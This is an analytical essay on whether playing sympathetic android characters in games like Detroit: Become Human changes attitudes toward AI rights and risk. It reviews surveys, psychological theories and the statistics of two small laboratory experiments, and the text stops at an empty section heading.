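# Whether playing as a sympathetic AI shifts attitudes toward AI rights and AI risk

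## What are these games, and what would count as a change of attitude?

In some video games, the player controls an artificial being that has feelings, forms friendships and suffers mistreatment by humans. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction have begun to ask whether playing these characters changes what people think about real artificial intelligence (AI). Players might come to believe that an AI system could matter morally, or that the law should protect it. They might also become more or less worried about the dangers of AI. Only a few studies have tested this with the games themselves, so much of the evidence comes from related experiments on robots, avatars and science fiction. Part of the debate rests on argument alone.

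### The two games

*Detroit: Become Human*, which the French studio Quantic Dream released in 2018, is set in Detroit in 2038. Its androids look and talk like people, but the developers write on the game's Steam page that "they are only machines serving humans." The player controls three of them in turn. Kara, a housekeeper, flees a violent owner to protect a young girl named Alice. Connor helps the police hunt androids that have broken free of their programming. Markus, who used to care for an elderly man, leads the androids' revolt. The developers advertise thousands of choices and dozens of endings, which range from talks about android rights to the destruction of every self-aware android. If one of the three characters dies, the story usually continues without them. The game had sold more than 15 million copies by January 2026, according to Quantic Dream's press release *Detroit* (2026).

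*Nier: Automata* (2017), by the Japanese studio PlatinumGames, is an action game that consists mostly of combat. Alien-built "machine lifeforms" have driven humanity to the moon, and an army of androids fights to win the Earth back. The player controls three of these soldiers: 2B, a composed fighter; 9S, a gentler scout who hacks into enemies; and A2, a discarded prototype who keeps to herself. According to PlatinumGames' *NieR:Automata* page, regulations forbid the androids to express emotions, though each has a personality. Some of the enemy machines are sympathetic too, including Pascal, who hates conflict and looks for a way to peace. The story changes viewpoint between playthroughs, which affects how it treats the enemy. The publisher, Square Enix, announced in February 2026 that shipments and digital sales had passed 10 million, up from nine million in December 2024 (Gematsu's *NieR*,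 2026). These figures count copies, so the number of people who reached an ending is smaller and unknown.

Both games use a personhood framing, in which the central question is whether the machine is someone who deserves rights. The *Terminator* films use a risk framing, in which the question is whether the machine will harm people or escape their control. A story can combine both framings. For example, the player can turn Markus's revolt into an open war of androids against humans.

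### Six attitudes that the question runs together

"Attitudes toward AI" can mean at least six things here: liking or trusting androids, believing that machines could be conscious, feeling moral concern for them, supporting legal rights for them, judging AI dangerous, and supporting limits on what people may build. Readers can easily mistake a study of one of these attitudes for a study of another.

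Two surveys show how differently people answer when asked about each of these separately. Quantic Dream built a questionnaire into *Detroit*'s main menu, where an android hostess called Chloe asks the player the questions. GamingPH's *Detroit Become Human Survey Results* (2018) reports the answers as of 21 June 2018, four weeks after the game's release. In the other, far more careful survey, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) questioned 3,500 American adults in three waves, one in 2021 and two in 2023, using samples that matched the national population. They defined "sentient" as able to have good and bad experiences.

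| Attitude | A question that gets at it | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking or trusting androids | Would you let one look after your children? | 50% yes, 24% no | GamingPH |
| Believing machines could be conscious | Could machines develop consciousness one day? | 71% yes, 13% no | GamingPH |
| Moral concern | Does it matter if an AI comes to harm? | Concern rose from 2021 to 2023 | Anthis and colleagues |
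| Supporting legal rights | Should sentient AI have legal rights? | 38% in favour (2023) | Anthis and colleagues |
| Judging AI dangerous | Could technology become a threat to mankind? | 72% yes, 18% no | GamingPH |
| Supporting limits | Should there be a ban on sentient AI? | 69% in favour (2023) | Anthis and colleagues |

A player might start *Detroit* sure that no machine could ever feel anything and finish it thinking that one day a machine might. That is a change in the second attitude. She could still, without contradiction, refuse to leave a child with a robot, regard legal rights for software as absurd, and expect advanced AI to be dangerous. She could also consistently become keener on a ban, because she thinks people should not build things they would then mistreat.

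Real respondents also combine these attitudes. If the 38% who wanted legal rights for sentient AI and the 69% who wanted to ban it come from the same pool of respondents, at least about 7% wanted both. The minimum overlap is much larger among the *Detroit* players. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43% thought both that machines could become conscious and that technology could threaten mankind. The attitudes also change at different rates. Between 2021 and 2023, Anthis and colleagues found significant rises in the belief that AI has mental faculties, in moral concern for it and in the feeling of being threatened by it. Support for legal rights barely changed, going from 37.2% to 38%.

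Even "rights" is too coarse a category for some purposes. Anthis and colleagues describe a study in which Lima and colleagues asked more than 1,400 people online about 11 possible rights for AI. Participants tended to reject most of them, including free speech and the right to enter contracts, but not protection from cruel treatment. A game could plausibly change opinions on cruelty but not on contracts, and a researcher who asked only about "robot rights" would miss the difference.

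Players' existing views also affect how much a game can change their attitudes. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) reports that the most common view in polling is that a future AI could be conscious and, if it were, would deserve some moral consideration, though not equal treatment with humans. A player who already held that view could agree with everything in *Detroit* and finish it with the same attitude. The paper also warns that these figures are uncertain, because an earlier survey on factory farming by the Sentience Institute, the organisation behind the American survey, failed to replicate.

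### Who can be wronged, and who can do wrong

The six attitudes reflect an older distinction in moral philosophy between moral patients and moral agents. A moral patient is a being with moral status, which means that it matters morally for its own sake and others can wrong it. A moral agent is a being that can do wrong and be blamed for it. A normal adult is both, while a newborn baby is only a patient. People who feel moral concern for AI or support rights for it treat it as a possible patient. People who fear AI treat it as something that acts, whether or not they would blame it.

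*The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021), a review of 294 academic works, uses the wider term "moral consideration", which does not require that the machine matter for its own sake. Someone might oppose kicking robots only because they think the habit harms the people who do it. That person supports a form of protection without granting the robot moral status, so a questionnaire needs a separate item to distinguish the two positions.

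Harris and Anthis note from earlier psychological work that people can rate a machine high as an agent and low as a patient. But in an experiment they cite by Lee and colleagues, changing how much an entity seemed to be a patient also changed how much agency people saw in it, while the reverse did not hold. If that carries over to games, a story that makes an android seem easier to hurt may also make it seem more capable of acting on its own, which is part of what makes an AI frightening. This is an inference, because the experiment did not involve a game.

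A British poll asked about both sides of this distinction. YouGov's *How much responsibility do we have to treat human-like AI well* reports that if an AI could think or feel like a human, 50% of respondents expected people to treat it poorly and 15% expected people to treat it well. Asked how an AI far cleverer than any human would treat people, 42% said poorly and 15% said well. Both worries are therefore already common among the public before anyone plays a game.

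### Why asking players is not enough

Asking people who have played *Detroit* about their attitudes can't easily show whether the game changes minds, because of self-selection. If players are warmer toward AI than everyone else, the game may have made them so, or they may have chosen it because they already liked androids.

Respondents to *Detroit*'s own questionnaire selected themselves twice, first by buying the game and then by choosing to reply to Chloe. Quantic Dream's *How Chloe Became Human* (2021) describes millions of anonymous answers to an optional list of 13 questions, with only the respondent's country recorded. Nobody can match these players to similar people who never played, or tell what the players thought beforehand. The size of the sample doesn't correct for self-selection.

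The early results also show how easily a change in who answers can look like a change of mind. CGMagazine's *In-game Survey Gives Glimpse at Acceptance to Robot Filled Future* reports that 79% of the people who had the game before its release expected machines to become a threat. By late June, the figure was 72%. The drop is at least as likely to come from a change in respondents as from the game calming people's fears, because the first group included reviewers and the second was mostly the paying public.

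Self-selection continues during play. Cobb (2019), in *The Question of Ethics in Detroit*, argues that players bring their existing attitudes to AI into their decisions, so someone who fears an android uprising will probably choose differently from someone who regards the androids as alive. Two people can therefore see quite different stories in the same game. If players who led a peaceful revolution later favour AI rights more than those who crushed it, their earlier attitudes may explain the whole difference.

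Measuring the same people before and after they play gets rid of some of this, since each player is compared with themselves, but attitudes can also change for reasons unrelated to the game. Between November 2021 and April 2023, a period during which a Google engineer publicly declared a chatbot sentient and ChatGPT came out, Americans became more concerned for AI and felt more threatened by it. A researcher who surveyed a group at those two times and had them play *Detroit* in between would very likely have found both increases even if the game had no effect. Separating the game's effect from that background change requires a control group, people who answer the same questions at the same times but do not play. The news matters less in a study that lasts one afternoon, but a control group is still necessary because answering a questionnaire once can change how people answer it the second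 time, and players may guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

### How big is a difference?

Studies in this field report many of their results as Cohen's *d*, which expresses the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average.) The formula is

*d* = (average of players − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

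Suppose players and a control group rate, from 1 to 7, how wrong it would be to harm a sentient AI. The players average 4.8 and the control group 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so here it is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

One way to interpret an effect size is by the share of players who would score above the average of a control group that didn't play the game. If the answers follow a bell curve, that share is 50% with no effect, about 58% with a small effect (*d* = 0.2), 69% with a medium effect (*d* = 0.5), and 79% with a large effect (*d* = 0.8).

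To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (*d* = 0.2) at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a researcher needs nearly 400 people in each group. For a *d* of 0.5, about 64 per group is enough. A study with 30 players and 30 controls will usually miss a small effect, and if it does find one, the estimate is probably too high. It also helps to check how *d* was calculated. In before-and-after studies, some researchers divide the average change by the spread of the changes instead of the spread of the answers, which can give a very different number from the same data.

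### What an ideal finding would look like

A randomized experiment would settle most of this if *Detroit* players' attitudes differed from a control group's several weeks after playing, but it would be expensive to run. A researcher would recruit several hundred adults who have never played *Detroit*, whatever their taste in games, and randomly assign them to play either it or another long, story-driven game with human heroes. Random assignment should ensure that the groups don't differ much at the start in how they feel about androids, and because both groups play something absorbing, gaming in general could not explain a later difference. Everyone would then answer questions on all six attitudes in a survey that doesn't mention the game.

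Two of these conditions are easy to skip. One is that the questions have to concern real AI systems. In *Detroit*, the androids can feel, so a player who wants freedom for Kara is responding to the facts of the story and can still think that a chatbot feels nothing. Carrying an attitude over from a game's characters to real systems is called transfer, and a study has to test for it directly. For example, players protect Alice for hours believing she is a human child, and may learn only late in the story that she is an android, so their fondness for her until then reveals little about how they feel toward machines. Cobb asks whether they would have treated her differently had they known.

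The delay between playing and answering also matters. A person who has just watched Kara die is upset, and that may affect their answer to a question about robot rights. If a month later they answer as they did before playing, the game affected only their mood.

Even the ideal experiment has practical problems. Some people will find the game tedious or distasteful and quit. If they are mainly people who dislike androids, the remaining players will look more sympathetic to androids than the original group. The standard remedy is to count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who quit. To learn what *playing* an android adds to hearing its story, the experiment also needs a third group that watches a recording of the same scenes without playing.

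## How could playing as an android change what a person believes about AI?

Psychological research on games and stories suggests several ways that playing Kara could change someone's beliefs. The player might take on her goals and feelings, get lost in the story, start to behave like her, or feel responsible for what she does. Nobody developed these theories to explain attitudes to AI, and most of the experiments behind them used war games, films or printed stories, so applying them to *Detroit* is mostly extrapolation.

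### "A Stormy Night"

Early in the game, Kara's owner, Todd, loses his temper after dinner with his daughter Alice and orders Kara not to move. If the player obeys, Twinfinite's *What Happens If You Don't Move As Kara in Detroit Become Human* explains, they have to stand and listen while Todd takes drugs, pulls off his belt and goes after Alice. The chapter then ends with the outcome that Prima Games's *Stormy Night 100% Completion* calls "Todd Kills Alice."

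If the player pushes Kara forward instead, she breaks through her programming on screen and becomes a "deviant," the game's word for an android that no longer has to follow orders. She can go upstairs before or after Todd, and if she goes first she can take a pistol from his room. The player gets through the fight by pressing buttons on cue. Kara's story ends if she fails to escape, according to Gamepressure's *Detroit Become Human* walkthrough. Researchers have also used this chapter in an experiment.

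### Taking on Kara's goals and feelings

The media researcher Jonathan Cohen set out an influential account of identification in 2001. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2010) summarizes it as viewers imagining themselves to be the character, by sharing the character's feelings and adopting their goals and viewpoint. A player who identifies with Kara is frightened of Todd and wants to get Alice out of the house.

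Klimmt, Hefner and Vorderer argue in *The video game experience as 'true' identification* that people who control a game character temporarily add the traits they value in that character to their picture of themselves. Film viewers, by contrast, mostly react to a hero as they would to another person, with liking or pity. The psychologists call the players' response "monadic" identification because player and character become one unit.

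Two small experiments support this account. In *Identification with the Player Character as Determinant of Video Game Enjoyment*, Hefner, Klimmt and Vorderer randomly assigned 30 male students to play the war game *Battlefield 2* for six minutes or watch a recording of the same level. On a five-point scale of identification, the players averaged 2.72 and the watchers 2.1, a Cohen's *d* of about 0.85, though with only 15 people in each group the true effect could be much smaller. *Cognitive Processes Involved in Video Game Identification* reports an experiment with 60 men, in which those who had played *Call of Duty 2* described themselves as less gentle and more soldier-like than a control group did.

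Both experiments, though, measured how players saw themselves. Someone who has just rescued Alice might feel braver and more protective without having changed their mind about machines. To affect beliefs about AI, identification would have to lead the player from "I felt Kara's fear" to "a machine like Kara could feel fear," and from there to "a real machine might." Neither experiment tested those steps, and there is some reason to doubt that players take them. Hefner and colleagues argue that players identify with roles that appeal to them. Kara's role in this scene appeals because of her courage and devotion to a child, and a player can take on both qualities without thinking about her being a machine.

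### Getting lost in the story

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) use "transportation" to mean absorption in a story through mental imagery, emotion and focused attention. They propose that absorbed readers argue less with what the story implies, feel more as if they had lived through its events, and give more weight to the experiences of characters they are attached to. In "A Stormy Night," a player who can hear Todd going after Alice is unlikely to stop and ask whether software can be afraid.

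In their first experiment, 97 undergraduates read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story thought such violence was more common (*d* of about 0.43). They also leaned toward tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, although that difference just missed statistical significance. Whether the story was laid out as magazine fiction or as a newspaper report made no difference to how absorbed the students were and very little to what they believed afterwards.

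Comparing more and less absorbed readers raises a problem much like self-selection, since people who already thought malls were dangerous might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this by asking 50 people about their beliefs several weeks before they read the story, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment with 258 readers, they used reading instructions to reduce absorption, and agreement with the story's implications fell too, which is stronger evidence that absorption itself changes beliefs.

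This theory bears more directly on AI than the others here because the readers changed their beliefs about the world, not just about themselves. One vivid attacker made a whole category of people seem more dangerous. Kara would have to make machines in general seem less dangerous. A film about a murderous robot could make viewers more afraid of machines through the same process. Green and Appel (2024) write that stories change people "at least temporarily," which leaves open how long the change lasts.

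Absorption and identification often occur together, but one can increase without the other. OnFiction reports an experiment by Tal-Or and Cohen in which 80 people watched altered versions of the film *The Brothers McMullen*. The versions differed in whether viewers learned of a character's good or bad deeds, and whether those deeds were in the character's past or future. Of the two responses, good deeds increased only identification, and knowing about future deeds increased only absorption. A game's writers could therefore make Kara more likeable without making her story more gripping.

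### Becoming more like the avatar

Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson introduced the Proteus effect in 2007. In their research, people with attractive avatars stood closer to the person they were talking to and revealed more about themselves than people with unattractive ones did (as described in *Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt*, Huang-Isherwood and Peña, 2021). One explanation is that people draw conclusions about themselves from how they look and act in the virtual world, much as an observer would. Another is that the avatar brings a stereotype to mind, which guides what they do.

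Ratan, Beyea and colleagues (2020), in *Avatar characteristics induce users' behavioral conformity with small-to-medium effect sizes*, combined the results of many such experiments and found that people tend to behave in line with their avatar's characteristics, with a small-to-medium effect. Martin Coesel, Biancardi and colleagues, in *The Hidden Face of the Proteus Effect*, consider the effect reliable but the processes behind it poorly understood. One puzzle comes from *Does the avatar embodiment moderate the Proteus effect?* (Dupraz, Beaudoin and colleagues, 2024), which found that people imagined walking more slowly when they had an elderly avatar, but that feeling more strongly present in the avatar's body did not increase the effect.

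Under this theory, a player who controls Kara, a domestic android, should conform to the stereotype and become more obedient or more caring. Once she breaks her programming, the player might become more defiant instead. These changes are different from believing that AI systems can suffer or deserve rights. They would affect attitudes to AI only if players who felt more like an android also came to see androids as more like themselves.

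Kara also looks human, and many machines do not. *Can non-humanlike avatars induce the proteus effect?* (2023) tested whether an avatar needs a human form to produce the effect. The researchers randomly assigned 134 people to an attractive or an unattractive non-humanlike avatar, which they used either through a virtual-reality headset or on a desktop computer. People with the attractive avatar saw it as more similar to themselves, which increased their social participation. The headset did not change the effect of the avatar's attractiveness, which suggests that an ordinary screen may be enough. But the study did not measure attitudes toward machines. Its results depended on identification with the avatar, so the Proteus effect and identification may be hard to separate in practice.

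### Feeling responsible for what Kara does

In *Detroit: Become Human*, a player who leaves Kara standing still can be blamed for Alice's death, unlike someone watching a film. Walkthroughs show that Kara doesn't act against Todd in every version of the game, although Waszkiewicz (2018) writes in *(Trans)humanism and the Postmodern Identities* that she does. This matters because the player is responsible for the rescue only if they could have done nothing.

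People feel guilty when they believe that they did something wrong and that they were the cause. Ahn, Grizzard and Lee (2021), in *How Do Video Games Elicit Guilt in Players?*, studied this with *Heavy Rain*, an earlier game by the makers of *Detroit*. They had 101 students play the same seven-minute scene, in which Scott Shelby questions a murder victim's mother until she cries. Beforehand, some students read that Shelby was a real detective and others that he was the killer in disguise. The worse students thought Shelby was, the guiltier they felt. They also felt guiltier when they took more responsibility for his actions, but they took less responsibility when they thought he was bad. Since Kara is so sympathetic, players should readily see her actions as their own. But players who obey the order not to move have an excuse, because they can tell themselves they only did what the game told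 them to do.

Huang-Isherwood and Peña cite earlier work in which players felt less guilt about victims who seemed non-human and more about opponents whose personal background they knew. Guilt may therefore depend on already seeing the victim as someone who can be wronged. In "A Stormy Night," the player still thinks Alice is human, so guilt about her death reveals little about attitudes to machines. A better test comes at the end of a successful revolution, when Chloe, the android in the main menu, asks the player to let her leave. The player knows she is an android and answers as themselves rather than as a character.

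Players can also feel guilty without changing their beliefs. They might bring their opinions into line with their actions, reasoning that if they disobeyed orders while playing as Kara, they must think androids shouldn't have to obey. That is a plausible extension of the theory, but Ahn and colleagues measured only guilt and what came before it.

Huang-Isherwood and Peña tested guilt and the Proteus effect in the same experiment. They had 179 students play a shooting game, either as gang members firing at police or as police firing at gang members. Those who played as gang members felt guiltier (*d* = 0.53). The researchers also asked, before and after the game, whether carrying a gun makes a person feel strong and safe. Agreement rose from 5.45 to 6.79 on a 17-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly by role. Because everyone played the game, the rise could have a cause other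 than playing. The role clearly affected guilt but had no clear effect on how players saw themselves, so finding one of these effects in *Detroit* players would not establish the other.

### How an experiment could tell these processes apart

These processes could all occur in the same player within the same ten minutes, but a researcher could separate them by changing one feature of the chapter at a time, because each theory predicts a different result.

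| Process | What it changes first | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | How players see themselves | A more likeable Kara has a larger effect, even if the story is no more gripping |
| Absorption | Beliefs that the story implies | People who watch a recording change as much as players, if it grips them equally |
| Proteus effect | Players' own behaviour | A different-looking Kara has a different effect, with the same story and choices |
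| Responsibility | How players feel about their actions | People who choose to rescue Alice change more than people whom the researcher tells to rescue her |

Simply comparing players with watchers would not be enough. If the players changed more, identification and responsibility could each explain it.

### What could keep the lesson inside the game

A player may finish the chapter convinced that Kara deserves her freedom, while knowing that people wrote her lines and a human actor performed her. The fear on Kara's face is a person's portrayal of fear, so it is not evidence about what a machine could feel.

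Green and Brock's finding that readers respond alike to fact and fiction may not remove this obstacle, because their story was about murderers, malls and psychiatric patients, all of which exist. *Detroit*'s writers assume that androids can have feelings, which is what a sceptic doubts. A sceptic may not become absorbed in the game at all. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students who read about a gay man at a fraternity reunion, those who found the story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. Quantic Dream tries to overcome such doubts from the start by having Chloe tell the player that "this is not just a story. This is our future."

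Another obstacle is that the androids look like people. As Waszkiewicz points out, only a light at the temple gives them away, and Kara herself spends most of the game mistaking Alice for a human. The androids keep their human faces even after they free themselves, and their white plastic skin appears mainly when Markus hides his identity for a broadcast or when guards force prisoners in a camp to reveal it. Most people encounter real AI as text on a screen or a voice from a speaker, without a face or body. A player could finish *Detroit* believing that anything that looks and suffers like a person deserves protection, and conclude that a chatbot deserves none. The game might make real AI seem *less* worthy of concern, because a chatbot looks so unlike Kara. No experiment described here tests that possibility.

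The androids also stand for groups of people. *Androids* (2020), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, interprets them as analogies for people of colour and lower social classes, with deliberate echoes of slavery and segregation. Bubnowska (2025), in *How decisive are you while playing a video game?*, points out that Markus has to ride in a separate android compartment on the bus. She also quotes the game's director, David Cage, who wanted "to talk about our society, about segregation, discrimination, domestic violence." If the android were human, "A Stormy Night" would be about a violent father and the servant who stands up to him. Players could come away thinking harder about racism or child abuse without changing how they think about AI.

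A player could learn both lessons. The comparison with human victims works only if the player accepts, at least within the story, that androids can suffer, and some players may then wonder whether real machines can too. To find out which lessons players learn, a researcher could ask them about racial prejudice as well as AI, and have a second group play a version in which Kara is a human housekeeper. If both versions changed attitudes to AI equally, the change would not depend on Kara being an android.

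Finally, players may side with the androids because the developers leave them little alternative. Bubnowska argues that the freedom to choose in *Detroit* is largely an illusion and that the design steers players toward sympathy. Most of the cruelty comes from humans, such as Todd and Zlatko, who kidnaps and tortures androids, while Kara is gentle and Connor honest. The developers also reward kindness early on, with a short scene if Connor saves a dying fish. In "A Stormy Night," a player who obeys Todd loses Alice, while one who rebels and escapes gets to continue Kara's story, so rescuing Alice is partly a way to keep playing.

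The steering is not complete. Bubnowska notes, citing Waszkiewicz, that the game awards trophies for violent and tragic endings as well as peaceful ones. Her evidence of steering comes from the game's design, not from measurements of how players react to it. If she is right, the steering should weaken the effect of responsibility most, because players who feel pushed can blame the game for what they did. It is much less of a problem for absorption, which doesn't require any choice. Green and Brock's readers couldn't change the story, and it still affected their beliefs. The steering also makes a player's decision to free Kara weak evidence of what that player thinks about AI.

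## What happened when researchers had people play Detroit: Become Human?

Only one research team appears to have measured attitudes to AI in people who had just played *Detroit* in a laboratory. "Playing with Morality," a manuscript Boch wrote with Bethany Jackson, Dean McDonnell, Gray Atherton, Michel Belyk and Liam Cross, reports two experiments, one with 35 people and one with 50. It is part of *From Pixels to Principles* (2025), Boch's doctoral dissertation at the Technical University of Munich. The manuscript was under review when she submitted the dissertation in March 2025 and appears not to have been published as of December 2026.

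All 85 participants played as Kara. The researchers compared people who played different chapters of her story, with no group that played a human hero, a different game or nothing. The two experiments could therefore show what one chapter adds to another, but not what playing as an android adds.

### Study 1: the same questions before and after

The 35 participants in Study 1 had an average age of 24 and were students at an art and technology college in Dun Laoghaire, Ireland. The researchers randomly assigned 18 to an experimental group and 17 to a control group, balancing the numbers of men and women. Each student answered five questions on paper, played two of Kara's chapters on a PlayStation 4, and answered the same questions again. Playing took between 15 and 35 minutes, depending on what the student did in the game.

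Boch and her co-authors do not name the two chapters, but they write that only the experimental group played one in which Kara grapples with the question of artificial consciousness. If this was "A Stormy Night," as it was in Study 2, that description overstates how much the chapter deals with the question. Kara breaks her programming to protect a child, but nobody debates whether she is conscious.

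The five questions came from the survey in *Detroit*'s main menu. They asked whether the student would consider a relationship with an android that looks human, let an android look after their children, and agree to emergency surgery by a machine. They also asked whether technology could become a threat to mankind and whether machines could one day develop consciousness. A "no" scored 0, "don't know" 1 and "yes" 2, with the scoring reversed for the threat question.

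Answers to two of the questions changed. Across all 35 students, the average for childcare rose from 0.54 to 1.11, or from leaning toward "no" to roughly undecided. The average for machine consciousness rose from 1.06 to 1.29. The table splits these changes by group. The researchers did not print the control group's averages for consciousness, but those can be calculated from the other figures.

| Question | Group | Before | After | Rise |
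|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you let an android take care of your children? | Experimental | 0.78 | 1.39 | 0.61 |
| | Control | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Could machines one day develop consciousness? | Experimental | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.22 |
| | Control | 1.12 | 1.35 | 0.24 |

The childcare result is the firmest in either experiment. Its *p*-value, the probability of seeing a change at least this large if there were really none, was below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after a strict correction for having asked five questions. The consciousness result (*p* = 0.019) would not remain significant after that correction. The *d* for consciousness is 0.26 when measured against the spread of the students' first answers and 0.42 against the spread of the changes. For childcare, both methods give about 0.7.

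### Did only one group change its mind about consciousness?

Boch and her co-authors conclude that only the experimental group became more inclined to believe in machine consciousness, and they attribute this to the chapter that only this group played. But their own averages show that the control group's scores rose too. The average among all 35 students rose from 1.06 before playing to 1.29 afterwards, which means their total rose from 37 points to 45. The experimental group went from 18 points to 22, so the control group must have gained the other four points. Since the control group had one member fewer, its average rose slightly more.

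The researchers based their conclusion on separate tests of each group. The rise was statistically significant in the experimental group (*p* = 0.042), and they reported no significant rise among the controls. But a significance test depends on how consistent the changes are as well as on their average size. The published figures for the experimental group are possible only if four of the 18 students moved up one step and nobody else changed their answer. If one of those four had given the same answer both times, the *p*-value would have been about 0.08, which is not statistically significant.

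The controls gained as many points, but less uniformly. At least one student must have jumped two steps, or some must have moved down while others moved up. The result for all 35 students implies a *p*-value of about 0.16 for the control group. The conclusion requires a direct comparison of the two groups' rises, which shows essentially no difference (*p* of about 0.9).

The researchers also write that the change on childcare "seems greater" in the experimental group, but the two rises differ by only 0.08 of a point, which chance could easily produce. The groups differed by much more before anyone played, at 0.78 and 0.29. Such a gap is unlikely when a large sample is randomly assigned, but it is fairly common with groups of 17 and 18.

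The experimental group did report a stronger emotional connection with Kara, averaging 3.74 on a five-point scale against 3.05 for the controls (*d* of about 0.8). Yet their beliefs changed by about as much as the controls' did. If attachment to Kara changed people's minds, the more attached group should have changed more. Study 1 therefore does not support the idea that identifying with Kara causes the change, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest link.

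### What the rise in both groups could mean

The students' stated willingness to leave a child with an android did increase. This could be an effect of the game. Both groups had just played as an android who looks after a frightened girl in a house where the danger is the android's human employer. Someone who had never thought about robot childcare would now have one vivid example of it going well.

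However, the study had no comparison group who skipped the game, so other explanations remain possible. The students answered the same five questions twice within about an hour, with a researcher present, after playing scenes in which an android cares for a child. They could easily have guessed which answer the researchers hoped to see change. If they had only wanted to please the researchers, they might also have become more open to a relationship with an android, but they did not. The researchers suspect, though, that many took "relationship" to mean a romance, which would have made their answers to this question harder to change.

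Answers to the question about a threat to mankind, which bears on the worry that sympathetic androids make people complacent about AI, did not change significantly in either direction. The researchers attribute this to deeply held concerns that half an hour of play cannot shift. They report no averages for this question. With 35 people, a before-and-after comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is at least about half the standard deviation of the changes, so the study could have missed a moderate drop in fear.

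A smaller problem is that the scoring treats "don't know" as the midpoint between "no" and "yes," so a student who moved from "no" to "don't know" counts the same as one who moved from "don't know" to "yes." Four students in the experimental group changed their answers about consciousness in one of these two ways, but readers can't tell from the published averages which change each student made.

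### Study 2: more measures, weaker comparison

Boch and her co-authors designed Study 2 to fix some of these faults. They recruited 50 people at Edge Hill University in England, aged 18 to 29 and mostly women, and set the playing time at 25 minutes. Everyone began with "A New Home," in which Kara does the housework. Half then played "A Stormy Night," and half played "Fugitives," in which Kara and Alice look for shelter for the night. "Fugitives" comes later in the story, so that group also played an android who had already broken free. Afterwards, everyone filled in questionnaires and met a different android in virtual reality.

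In Study 2, the researchers assigned people to the two chapters based on their experience with *Detroit* rather than at random, putting the more experienced players in the "Stormy Night" group. Any difference between the groups could therefore reflect experience rather than the chapter they played, even though the researchers had written after Study 1 that future studies "should more precisely control for gaming experience." They also measured attitudes only after play, so nobody can check whether the groups already differed.

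This brings self-selection into the experiment, and Study 1 gives a rough idea of how much it could matter. Four of its students had played the game before, and they averaged 4.24 for emotional connection with Kara, compared with 3.30 for the other 31, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. The researchers treated that gap as unimportant because it just missed significance (*p* = 0.054), but with only four people in one group, even a large difference can fail to reach significance.

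In Study 2, the "Stormy Night" group identified more with Kara on all four questions about her. For example, they were more likely to say they would be upset if she died (*d* = 0.79) and that they had a deep emotional connection with her (*d* = 0.72). The more frightening chapter could have caused this, but so could a few returning fans in that group, since these gaps are all smaller than the one between new and returning players in Study 1. The researchers do not report how many people in Study 2 had played before.

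### Androids as partners, carers and citizens

Participants rated their views of androids on scales from 0 to 100 in the attitude questionnaire. The table shows the gap between the groups on 12 of the items. The "Stormy Night" group gave the higher rating on all 12.

| What participants rated | Gap (*d*) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Androids as platonic partners at home | 0.88 | Yes |
| Having sexual relations with an android | 0.83 | Yes |
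| Androids as romantic partners | 0.71 | Yes |
| Androids as child carers | 0.47 | No |
| Androids as a benefit to society | 0.43 | No |
| Androids as friends of humans | 0.41 | No |
| Androids in life-or-death hospital work | 0.39 | No |
| Androids in nursing, education or social work | 0.29 | No |
| Androids doing housework | 0.27 | No |
| How much autonomy androids should have | 0.23 | No |
| How androids should be treated | 0.17 | No |
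| How much emotional capacity they should have | 0.03 | No |

Two further items, on whether androids raise ethical issues and whether they are a blasphemy against nature, also showed no significant gap.

The items closest to moral status are near the bottom of the table. The item on treatment seems to use a scale on which 0 meant that androids are equal to tools, 50 to pets and 100 to humans. Playing for ten minutes as an android hunted through a house by Todd, rather than one looking for a bed with Alice, made little visible difference to where people placed androids on that scale. The large gaps are all on items about companionship, which belong under liking or trusting androids rather than moral status, because a person can want a robot partner and still think of it as a possession.

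This pattern would be odd if the chapter had caused it. "A Stormy Night" has no romance, and its main android protects a child. Yet the gap on child carers was only about half as large as the one on platonic partners, and it narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.053). Boch and her co-authors argue that games change attitudes only on the themes that players meet in them, but the clearest differences in Study 2 were on other themes. A group with more returning *Detroit* players could easily produce this pattern, because people who enjoy android stories may also be more open to android partners. All 12 gaps point the same way, which fits that explanation but would also fit a small general effect of the chapter.

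This part of the manuscript misprints several statistics. For example, it gives the test value (*t*) as 31.1 for platonic partners and 29.2 for sexual relations. With 25 people in each group, *t* should be about 3.5 times *d*, so a *d* of 0.88 requires a *t* of 3.11, not 31.1. Likewise, 29.2 should be 2.92. Another *p*-value appears as 1.55, which is impossible for a probability and presumably should be 0.155. The corrected figures agree with each other, so the errors do not change the results.

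Most of the *p*-values for the questionnaires also come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, halving the *p*-value. That is defensible if the researchers committed to a direction in advance. They did predict higher scores in the "Stormy Night" group, but they do not label the tests as one-tailed, and they used two-tailed tests for the trust game and the moral dilemmas. Under two-tailed tests, the three companionship items remain significant, but one identification item, about being touched if Kara died, loses significance as its *p*-value rises from 0.038 to about 0.08.

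The researchers compared the two groups on 33 measures without correcting for the number of tests. If the groups did not differ, one or two comparisons would be expected to be significant at the usual 5% threshold. Twelve were, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. The difference on the item about platonic partners remains significant even after a strict correction for the 14 attitude questions. The groups probably did differ, but because of how the researchers formed them, it is unclear whether the chapter contributed to the difference.

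### Meeting another android

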